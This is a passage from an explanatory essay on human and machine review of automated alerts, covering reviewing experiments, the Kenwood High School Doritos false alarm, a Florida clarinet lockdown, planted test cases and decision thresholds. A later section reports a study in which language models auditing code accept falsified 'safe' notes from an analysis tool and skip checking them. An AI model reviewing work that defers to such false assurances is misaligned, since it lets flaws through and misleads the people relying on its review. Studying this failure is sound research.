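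Comparing departments with and without labels would not solve the problem, since a department that prints a careful warning may also train and supervise its detectives better. A police force could get a more reliable answer by varying the label at random. Leaving the warning off might be hard to justify, but half of the reports could carry the usual wording and half could list what counts as corroboration, such as fingerprints, phone location or a purchase record. The force would then record how often detectives obtained such evidence before making an arrest. This would not require knowing which matches were correct.

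## Mandatory human confirmation

An officer can read an advisory label and still act on the alert. Mandatory review is meant to prevent this by barring action until a person has confirmed the alert. But requiring a review doesn't guarantee a good decision. The quality of the decision depends on what the reviewer sees, how much time she has and how much work each review takes. Even a correct decision is useful only if it reaches everyone who could act on the alert.

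### What the reviewer sees and how long she has

Reviewers often see only what the software has selected. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes software that labels objects in footage from a school's security cameras and sends images of any apparent gun to a remote operations centre, where a person validates them before an alert goes to the police. ZeroEyes, which sells such a system, told Undark that the screens in its centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun and that its staff do not see a live feed. This protects the privacy of everyone else on camera, but it also means that an analyst may not see what happened in the minutes before the alert, such as a student taking the supposed weapon out of an instrument case.

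An analyst who sees a blurred dark object and knows that the software classified it as a gun has little evidence to contradict the alert. The reviewer of school messages who saw only the flagged text was in much the same position.

Undark puts the whole process, from capturing the image to sending officers, at less than five seconds, so the analyst can hardly have more than two or three. The case for such haste is that shootings are quick. At Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, a student fired ten shots in 17 seconds. (The school had gun detection software from another company, Omnilert, but it raised no alert because the gun was not visible to the cameras running it. A reviewer would have had nothing to confirm.)

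A faster review removes only part of the delay, however, because police still have to travel. In a Maryland case described below, the review took up to two minutes, and police arrived six minutes after a principal reported the alert. If the gun had been real, cutting the review to five seconds might have brought police in about six minutes instead of eight. That would help, but reviewers would have almost no time to recognise a harmless object.

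### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Rejecting an output usually takes more work than accepting it, because the reviewer may have to explain why or supply something better. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Each participant saw ten emissions tables, each with a statement of what one figure was "according to the AI", and marked the statement correct or incorrect. The rules for deciding were at the bottom of every screen.

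About half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to type the right one. Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, for which the AI gave four wrong figures and three right ones.

People who had to type the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures than people who only had to click. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Overall, they answered correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for people who only had to click (p = 0.028). Accuracy no longer differed after Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and time spent.

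The raw accuracy scores limit how large one change can have been relative to the other. If people accepted *u* percentage points more of the wrong figures and rejected *o* points fewer of the right ones, then with four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy changed by (3*o* − 4*u*)/7 points. The reported difference is 2 points, so *o* = (14 + 4*u*)/3. For example, if people accepted 5 points more of the wrong figures, they must have rejected about 11 points fewer of the right ones. This is rough because the scores are rounded, and the true difference in accuracy could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points.

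On the raw scores, the extra work reduced mistaken rejections by more than it reduced correct ones. It let more errors through, as Beck and colleagues emphasise, but it also made people more selective about what they rejected. This may be because people who think a figure is wrong, and have to look for the right one, sometimes find that the AI had it right.

The same requirement could do harm where most alerts are false. With the changes in the example, it would lower accuracy once more than about 69 per cent of the outputs were wrong. In all four health systems that tested the newer sepsis model, more than 70 per cent of alerts were false. Rejecting an alert is then usually correct, so any work required to reject one mostly burdens reviewers who are making the right decision.

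Neither group did well. Someone who rejected all seven figures without looking would have been right 57 per cent of the time. Requiring people to review a figure does not give them the knowledge to judge it. Participants spotted 82 per cent of errors such as confused digits and about 77 per cent of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding of the rules. Only 21 per cent accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

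Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, for finishing among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on either kind of mistake. It was a weak test of incentives, because an average participant could expect to gain only 7.5 pence from it. Participants may also have been trying hard already, and made mistakes because they did not know the accounting rules.

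Reviewers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. In the adjusted analysis, people who took longer accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more right ones. Managers can therefore infer little about the quality of reviews from the time spent on each case.

Reviewers' attitudes towards AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Most of the AI's figures were wrong, which favoured sceptics. They might well have done worse than enthusiasts if the AI had nearly always been right.

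The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes the AI caused. Ten tables are also very few compared with the number of alerts in a working day, and Beck and colleagues note that typing a correction might feel more burdensome as a task goes on.

Permission requests from AI coding agents, which write and run software for a user, have a similar imbalance. Approving a request takes a keystroke, while refusing it stops the work and may require the user to find out what the agent was about to do and suggest an alternative. Users will therefore probably approve most requests even if they read few of them, so a high approval rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate.

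### The power to adjust a recommendation

Some reviewers can change an output instead of only accepting or rejecting it. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment on this with 292 students at ETH, a Swiss technical university. The students read short personal profiles and predicted how well each person had done in a maths test. They could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from other people. Sele and Chugunova chose human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

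When students had to submit the model's recommendation unchanged, 66 per cent preferred to use the model. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and students were more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did, they tended to adjust them by less.

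This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reviewers will catch a model's worst errors. But the students may have had no way to tell which recommendations were badly wrong, because they saw only the profiles, and the model presumably used much the same information. If so, its largest errors would concern people with misleading profiles, such as a very good mathematician with an unpromising school record, and those profiles would have misled the students too. A reviewer with a second source of information might have done better.

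Students also left the model's recommendations unchanged more often than nearly identical ones from humans. The experiments with teachers' evaluations and Dutch civil servants found no such preference for machine advice, so the source of the advice may matter only in some tasks.

The increase in uptake is another reason for caution. If people accept a system more readily because a person can correct it, adding human review could lead an organisation to use a detector it would otherwise have rejected, even if the reviewers correct nothing. However, the students chose between two sources of advice of equal quality, so the experiment does not show that the power to adjust makes people accept a bad system.

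### Alerts that block work

Clinicians can close an ordinary alert in a hospital's prescribing software with a click, and those in the New York study closed almost all of the drug alerts they received. A blocking alert stops the doctor from completing the order until she deals with it, so dropping the order takes much less effort than going ahead.

In a 2010 trial by Strom and colleagues, a blocking alert reduced the number of unwanted drug orders, but the trial stopped early because the alert had delayed patients' treatment. Both results occurred because doctors are less likely to place an order when doing so is difficult, whether or not the alert is correct for that patient.

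This kind of delay can happen without over-reliance. A doctor may know that the alert is wrong for her patient and still be unable to get past it quickly. A hospital that counted only dropped orders would record her case as a success.

Blocking makes most sense when the alert is usually right or when waiting does little harm. Suppose one in ten orders that set off an alert is dangerous, and doctors would otherwise go ahead with all ten. Blocking them is worthwhile only if preventing the dangerous order does more good than delaying the nine safe ones does harm. Nine delays may do little harm if the prescriptions are routine and could wait until the afternoon, but the harm from a single delay could outweigh the benefit if a seriously ill patient needs the drug at once.

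### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

The public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, have used Omnilert since 2023. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains how the review is supposed to work. Trained staff in the district's central safety department look at each alert and either validate it and call the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody takes further action. Other administrators, including principals, receive the alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed.

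On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, holding a bag of Doritos and waiting for a lift home after football practice. According to the students' lawsuit, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, Omnilert's software flagged the bag as a gun with 90 per cent confidence. The company's monitoring team looked at an image, approved the alert and forwarded it.

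| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| **7:04 pm** | The district and the police received the alert |
| **7:05–7:06 pm** | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| **7:17 pm** | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| **7:21 pm** | A dispatcher sent officers, according to the lawsuit |
| **7:23 pm** | The first officer arrived |

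At least six police cars came. Officers, several with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the cancellation had not stopped the response. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could easily overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to reach the safety staff and police had told her they had cleared the grounds.

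The students' lawyers describe her actions differently. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports their claim that she overrode the cancellation, which would mean she knew of it. IBTimes UK summarizes the complaint more cautiously, saying she did not acknowledge the notice. If she missed it, the district needed a better way to deliver cancellations. If she saw it and disagreed, the district needed an enforced rule requiring her to speak to the safety office before anybody called the police.

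People who handled the alert later could also have stopped the response. The principal sent a screenshot of Allen with the bag to the school's police officer, who forwarded it. The students allege that the officers who came to the school had this picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that those officers had not seen the cancellation either. By then, according to the school district, the software's possible match had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. One officer said at the scene, "It's the Omnilert", so at least one of them knew or guessed where the report had come from.

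Under the written procedure, Omnilert's staff had to approve an alert before the district's staff saw it, and the district's staff had to validate it before anyone called the police, so a rejection at either stage should have prevented a police response. But fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, and any of them could start a response by phone. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so after a false alert, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14 per cent. With three recipients it would be 3 per cent. The real chances were surely much lower, because the district has received thousands of alerts, but each extra recipient makes it more likely that someone will bypass the review.

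The inspector general therefore recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and that senior school staff and police receive training twice a year. The school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, the inspector general warned, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

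If the principal did miss the message, training is the least convincing of these remedies, because knowing what a cancellation means would not make her notice one while she is studying a picture. According to the lawsuit, she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the officials had cancelled it. If the link had led to a cancellation notice by then instead of the video, she would have had no picture to send.

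The inspector general found no bias in the software and concluded that it had reacted to the position and movement of Allen's hand. Allen, who is Black, is now in therapy. His grandfather still believes that race played a part and questions whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white. Testing the software cannot settle that question because it concerns how people responded.

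After the incident, the then superintendent defended the system in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, explaining that people have to verify a threat before police respond. That was the procedure, but this time the reviewers had rejected the threat and police responded anyway. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that Omnilert maintained its system "operated as designed". The company has since apologised for what the students went through and told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

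The students sued Omnilert, the school system, the county and several individuals on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK and Eberhart's *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (2026). They want damages and an order barring the schools from using Omnilert until the district improves its training and procedures. No court has yet ruled on their allegations.

### A clarinet in Florida

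In *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, Jacobs reports that gun-detection software at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. The school's district pays ZeroEyes $250,000 for the service, and the company's analysts are supposed to confirm each alert before they notify the school or the police, but they failed to stop this one. The school went into a "code red" lockdown, and police responded.

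The principal told parents that there had been no threat but asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. This suggests the student was holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the analysts' mistake is easier to understand, though a view from another camera or a call to the school office might have corrected it. A second analyst looking at the same picture might well have made the same mistake.

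In defense of its overall record, ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 guns, real and fake. Readers cannot calculate what share of its alerts are true without the number of false alerts, and because the count combines real and fake guns, it does not show how many dangerous situations the company found. The school district called the system an effective deterrent but gave reporters no figures on confirmed threats.

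Better judgement by the analysts would have prevented the lockdown in Florida. At Kenwood, Omnilert's monitoring team made the same kind of mistake as those analysts, but the district's reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, so better judgement on their part would not have helped. An audit of whether the district reviewers' decisions were correct would count Kenwood as a success. To find the failure, an auditor would have to check whether anyone had acted on a cancelled alert.

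### Why keep a reviewer at all

Kenwood made the news because human review failed to prevent a police response, but most of the time review apparently did prevent one. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts in Baltimore County's schools required anyone to notify the police. A lawyer for the students says the county has 12 false positives a day, which would be more than 4,000 a year if that rate held. A system that called the police automatically could send armed officers to each one.

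Twelve false alerts a day is not especially frequent for the amount of monitoring, since the inspector general counted 9,500 cameras and the rate is about one a day for every 800. But the lawsuit cites the inspector general as finding that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The Banner's wording is narrower, which could matter because an alert for a toy gun or a guard's holstered pistol might be accurate and still not require a call to the police.

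The number of avoided call-outs does not measure how well reviewers recognise guns, since someone who cancelled every alert without looking would avoid even more. County officials have said that Omnilert captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, but they have not published how often reviewers recognised a real threat.

Evidence from child welfare suggests that reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff who decided which calls to a child abuse hotline needed investigation, using software that gave each case a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score misestimated the risk, so they were not just rejecting recommendations at a fixed rate, as a tired or generally distrustful reviewer might.

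This evidence is more realistic than an experiment with invented patients, because the staff were making real decisions about families and did not know that anyone would later compare how they responded to right and wrong scores. They also had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had only a profile, and the gun analysts in Florida had only pictures. Skitka's simulator crews could check gauges and a map, but they were busy flying.

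The hotline staff missed some wrong scores, and evidence from one agency cannot establish how reviewers elsewhere would behave. But the staff rejected wrong recommendations even when this required a supervisor's approval, which takes much more effort than typing in a number. Beck and colleagues' participants had £1.95 and perhaps a small bonus at stake, whereas a hotline worker who accepted a score that was far too low might leave a child in danger.

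## Review procedures designed to make people check

Unlike the hotline staff, many reviewers do not look at the available contrary evidence, or look only after the machine's answer has shaped what they expect. An organisation can adjust the timing of the machine's answer, make the evidence easier to check, or let reviewers see the system fail.

### Judging first

Reviewers who have to form their own view before they see the machine's answer cannot simply adopt it. Psychologists call such requirements cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. Some versions of the task showed participants its suggestion at once, usually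 with an explanation. The three forcing versions either showed the suggestion only after participants had made their own choice, which they could then revise, made them wait 30 seconds for it, or showed it only if they clicked a button.

| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 42% | 49% |
| **Suggestion shown at once** | 56% | 8% |
| **Forcing versions** | 57% | 27% |

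Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also followed good advice less often. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 67 per cent with forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their accuracy by 19 points. At those rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. Sepsis alerts are wrong far more often than that, but the Metropolitan Police's live face matches are not.

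The three devices did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show that judging first made the difference. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others, so an organisation that adopts it to guard against errors by its least reflective reviewers may gain less than it expects.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to police work. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from real face recognition software that was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the advice automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed it for 27 per cent of those pairs. Having to ask for the advice made them slightly less accurate on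 pairs the software got right and somewhat more accurate on pairs it got wrong, though the improvement was not significant. Overall accuracy was about the same.

In a second experiment, everyone saw the software's verdict. Some people also saw a similarity score automatically, while others could ask for it. People who asked for the score followed the verdict less often than people who saw it automatically. They probably asked when they already doubted the verdict, and the score did not change their minds. The score did not make them more accurate either.

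The study that came closest to testing a procedure in which people judge before seeing the software's answer had 86 participants. They gave their own answer, saw the software's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and then answered again. The table shows the results as shares of all pairs.

| | Advice shown at once | Judging first |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejected the software's correct answer** | 5.6% | 4.0% |
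| **Ended with the software's wrong answer** | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| **Right overall** | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance but also leads people to disregard correct advice more often. Participants who had to ask for advice did disregard correct advice more often. In the table, however, those who judged first rejected fewer correct answers and shared more wrong answers with the software. The findings differ because Kokje and colleagues count over-reliance only where participants saw advice, which gives 0.9 per cent. In another 1.9 per cent of pairs, participants had already made the same mistake as the software on their own, so they did not disagree with it and received no advice.

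People working alone gave the same wrong answer as the software on 26 per cent of the face pairs it got wrong. When they saw its advice from the start, the figure was 28 per cent. Much of what looks like deference may therefore be people finding the same faces confusing, which asking them to judge before they see the advice cannot fix. These shared mistakes matter when a human confirmation is counted as evidence.

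The procedure did help people handle disagreements with the software. They changed their answer 59 per cent of the time when the software was right and only 16 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Person and software independently agreed at first on about 85 per cent of pairs. Both were wrong in only about 2 per cent of these, compared with an error rate of 7.5 per cent for the software alone. Only the other 15 per cent of pairs needed a second look, so the extra time was modest.

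Having reviewers judge before they see the machine's answer is awkward with alerts, because the alert itself reveals that answer. ZeroEyes's analysts could judge independently only if the company mixed in pictures that the software had not flagged. A detective reviewing a face match could do this more easily, by writing down the witness's description and deciding what would rule a suspect out before opening the result. In the Williams case, the detective would have recorded the suspect's height before anyone saw Williams's photograph.

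### Making the evidence cheap to check

People may skip a check because it is not worth the effort to them. In a simplified model, a reviewer checks an alert when *w* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *w* is the chance that checking will expose a mistake, *L* is the effort she would accept to avoid that mistake, and *c* is the effort of checking. If one alert in 20 is wrong and she would do ten minutes' work to avoid confirming a wrong one, a check is worth at most 30 seconds of her time. She would therefore skip a four-minute check even if she were able to do it.

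Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations often failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal gains little from an AI's list of calories for each ingredient, because she would have to guess those too.

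Five experiments tested the argument by having a total of 731 people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance when the maze was easy, but when it was hard, people who received an explanation over-relied less than people who received only the answer. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more, and people also put a higher monetary value on them. A maze suits the theory unusually well because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall, while few alerts come with proof that clear.

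Alerts differ in how much work they leave to the reviewer. Suppose the school district's software sends a reviewer the words "I'm going to kill them all" and a threat score of 92. To learn what the student meant, she must open the account, find the document and read around the sentence, which might take four minutes. At that rate, the year's 10,089 alerts would take about 670 hours. If each alert instead showed the sentence highlighted in its paragraph, under a title such as "Short story, final draft", with the teacher's assignment beside it, she could dismiss one like this in ten seconds. If every alert took ten seconds, the year's total would be 28 hours. The surrounding paragraph can show her that the software is wrong, but the score cannot, because it is only the software's own rating.

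Reviewers save effort only if they take in what the screen shows them. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The students could check a diagnosis by clicking on the relevant tanks and flow meters, and on average they opened more than 90 per cent of the readings they needed. As the effort argument predicts, they checked less thoroughly when a fault was complicated enough to require test adjustments to the system. This happened mainly among students whose aid would also carry out the repair.

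When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it, although 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to refute it and would have appeared in an audit log as careful reviewers. Students who caught the mistake had spent longer on each reading than before, while those who missed it had kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it checked the readings without paying attention, much like people in earlier research who looked at something without seeing it.

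Reviewers might pay closer attention if part of the work is left to them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which incomplete explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. A nurse with a dozen patients might just find an incomplete explanation annoying, and hiding evidence that would let her refute an alert at a glance seems likely to slow her down.

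### Practice with a system that fails

People who have only seen a system work have little reason to check it, even if they have been told it can fail. Manzey's group in Berlin used the spacecraft simulation to test whether seeing the diagnostic aid fail in training changes this. In one experiment with 24 participants, some saw wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. Five of the 24 participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, which is too few to show whether the training prevented such errors.

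Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied missed alarms in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They warned all participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the group, the aid then failed to report two of the ten faults in training. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

Of the students who had received only the warning, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The warning, which was much like an advisory label, evidently did little on its own. But when the aid missed another fault later in the test, only 22 per cent of the warning-only group overlooked it, so they had learned nearly as much from a single failure on the job as the others had from training. Whether it is acceptable for people to learn this way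 depends on the consequences of the first failure.

Students who had seen misses in training worked harder, making about 19 checks a minute while the system appeared normal, against 14 for the others. The training did not help them reject wrong advice. When the aid gave one wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of all participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The trained students had learnt that the alarm could miss a fault, but not that the diagnosis could be wrong. A training programme that aims to stop people following false alerts therefore has to include false alerts. The analysis covered only 23 students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the groups at the first miss was unlikely to be due to chance.

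The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but they also suggest that specific practice can reduce a specific error, at least for an afternoon.

How long the benefit lasts in ordinary work is unclear. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to guess occupations from 50 short biographies, with help from an AI that was wrong one time in five. Participants could have noticed its mistakes throughout, but they generally followed more of them as the task went on. For those who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

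Zhang and colleagues expected that splitting the work into ten short sessions would help, but people in those sessions over-relied more on average. The participants complained about the number of sessions, and the sample was small. The rise in over-reliance may also reflect growing trust in the AI rather than tiredness. Rest could help a tired reviewer but would not correct a mistaken belief that the AI is reliable.

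### Planting test cases in the stream

Airport baggage screening repeats the lesson during ordinary work. The X-ray machine inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags, and screeners learn shortly afterwards whether they caught the fake weapon. The same method can provide cases with known answers, which most records of alerts lack.

Suppose an organisation slips 100 known false alerts and 100 known true ones into a reviewer's queue. She confirms 20 of the false alerts and 85 of the true ones, so her estimated error rates are 20 and 15 per cent. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 4 percentage points for the false alerts. Her true rate of confirming false alerts is therefore probably between 12 and 28 per cent. Halving that range would take four times as many false alerts.

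The organisation can also estimate what share of its ordinary alerts are true. Call that share *x*. If the reviewer confirms a share *t* of true alerts and *u* of false ones, the share of ordinary alerts she confirms is *c* = *t*·*x* + *u*·(1 − *x*), which rearranges to

*x* = (*c* − *u*) / (*t* − *u*)

If she confirms 24 per cent of ordinary alerts, then *x* is (0.24 − 0.20)/(0.85 − 0.20), or about 6 per cent. When true alerts are rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in *u*. If *u* were 16 per cent, *x* would be nearly 12 per cent, and if *u* were 24 per cent, *x* would be zero. A few hundred test cases are enough to find a reviewer who confirms everything, but not to measure a detector's reliability precisely.

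All of this depends on the test cases resembling real ones. A reviewer who can recognise planted alerts by their format or timing will check those carefully and hurry through the rest. Easy test cases would also overstate her accuracy. The planted false alerts should include the kinds of lyrics and short stories that the software wrongly flags, because she will see these in the real queue.

Test cases can also offset reviewers' tendency to miss rare things. Adding 1,000 realistic planted threats to the school district's 10,089 alerts would raise the share of threats in the queue from 0.9 to 9.8 per cent and add 33 hours of review. The reviewer would then see a threat about every 20 minutes instead of once in four hours.

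If planted threats reverse the caution that Caruso and colleagues linked to rarity, reviewers will likely confirm more of the real threats but also more of the harmless messages. Confirming an extra 10 per cent of the 90 real threats would catch nine more, while confirming an extra 1 per cent of the 9,999 harmless messages would add about 100 false alarms. A school might accept that trade-off if the next step is a conversation with a counsellor, but probably not if it is a police visit.

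The system must also withdraw a planted alert before anyone except the reviewer can see it, because a test alert sent out as widely as the one at Kenwood could start a police response too.

Planted alerts don't help with events that the detector misses, because the reviewer is still responding only to alerts. To test for those events, an organisation has to plant some that produce no alert, as the Berlin group did in training. This is possible where people watch the underlying scene or data, as baggage screeners do, but not where an analyst's screen is blank until the software finds something.

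### Language models as reviewers

An organisation might instead give the review to a language model, which does not get bored but can still defer to the tool it is supposed to check. Liu and Gao (2026) found this in *Trusting the Tool* when they had models audit computer code for security flaws. They used real functions, or units of code, in two versions, one with a flaw and one after programmers had fixed it. With each function, the model received notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it.

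Liu and Gao falsified some of the notes, claiming either that a flawed function contained the safety check it lacked (a false assurance) or that a repaired function lacked a check it contained (a false alarm). They compared the models' verdicts with those the models gave when the notes on the same operations were true. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors.

False assurances reduced accuracy. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64 per cent when they gave false assurances, and the worst-affected models lost 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Deepseek-chat cleared more of the repaired functions with false alarms (79 per cent) than with true notes (67 per cent), apparently because the alarm directed it to the line containing the check.

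To compare the two effects, Liu and Gao calculated how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim and subtracted one from the other:

*A* = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes)]

The first bracket covers flawed functions and the second covers repaired ones. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, *A* would be zero. Liu and Gao made their prediction before running seven new models, and the average *A* was 0.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24.

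In the ordinary audits, deepseek-chat's answers disputed at least 80 per cent of the false alarms but as few as 28 per cent of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances. Much of the gap in the ordinary audits therefore came from whether the model checked the claims at all. Refuting an assurance may still be somewhat harder, because it requires showing that something is absent.

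The models' checking of false alarms is less encouraging for anyone who wants a reviewer of alerts than it first looks, because a false alarm can leave a model's verdict unchanged if the model would have called the function flawed anyway. When shown false alarms, the first four configurations that Liu and Gao tried cleared between 32 and 79 per cent of the repaired functions, so the worst failed to reject about two-thirds of the false alarms. In the separate check, deepseek-chat also wrongly rejected 45 per cent of the tool's valid concerns. A reviewer that rejects 79 per cent of false alarms and 45 per cent of valid ones is better than chance, but it would discard much good evidence.

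Liu and Gao tried several remedies for false assurances, some modelled on the review procedures for people. The table shows how much deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed functions changed when the notes contained false assurances.

| Change to the procedure | First set of functions | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| **Notes reworded as claims to verify** | +18 points | +8 points, not significant |
| **Source line printed beside each note** | No effect | Not tested |
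| **Verdict given before seeing the notes** | +5 points | Not tested |
| **Separate check, refuted notes removed** | +6 points | Not tested |
| **Separate check, refuted notes shown as refuted** | +13 points | +12 points |

Printing the source line is a simple way to show where a note came from, but the model did not use the line, even though it contradicted the false note. Similarly, the 11 students in Berlin opened the right readings but followed the wrong diagnosis. Committing to a verdict first did little to counter false assurances, but it was the only change that made true notes measurably more useful.

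The separate check worked best. It doubled the number of calls to the model, but in the final test it did not reduce deepseek-chat's accuracy when the notes were true. The check often refuted true concerns, but this apparently did less harm in that test because the auditing step could still read the code and reach its own verdict. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was only 6 points, and detection of flaws with true notes fell by 5 points. Neither change was significant. The evidence for this remedy therefore comes mainly from one model reading isolated functions with notes the researchers invented.

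The rewording looked like the best of the first four remedies, and chance alone would produce so large a gain only about one time in a thousand. Yet most of the gain disappeared on new code. A test can easily mislead an organisation that tunes its own reviewer in this way, so anyone who chooses a prompt by its score on planted test cases should score it again on cases that played no part in the choice.

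## Incentives to act on an alert

A reviewer who knows exactly how likely an alert is to be true still has to weigh the harm from each possible mistake before deciding whether to act. Acting on a false alert causes harm C_F, such as the distress of a student whose home the police visit for no reason. Ignoring a true alert causes harm C_M, such as a preventable attack.

### The action threshold

If an alert has a probability *p* of being true, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)·C_F, because acting is a mistake only when the alert is false. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p*·C_M. Acting is therefore the better choice when

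*p*·C_M > (1 − *p*)·C_F

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is *r* times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*).

In the school district example, 0.9 per cent of the alerts were true. Suppose the staff cannot tell one alert from another.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Action threshold | Best response to the alerts |
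|---|---|---|
| **10 times** | 9.1% | Ignore them all |
| **99 times** | 1.0% | Ignore them all |
| **200 times** | 0.5% | Act on them all |
| **1,000 times** | 0.1% | Act on them all |

There are 111 false alerts for every true one, so a school should act on alerts only if it considers a miss more than 111 times as bad as a false alarm. Two schools with the same software and the same knowledge of its faults could therefore behave in opposite ways. A school that considers a miss 99 times as bad would ignore all 10,089 alerts, while one that considers it 200 times as bad would act on all of them.

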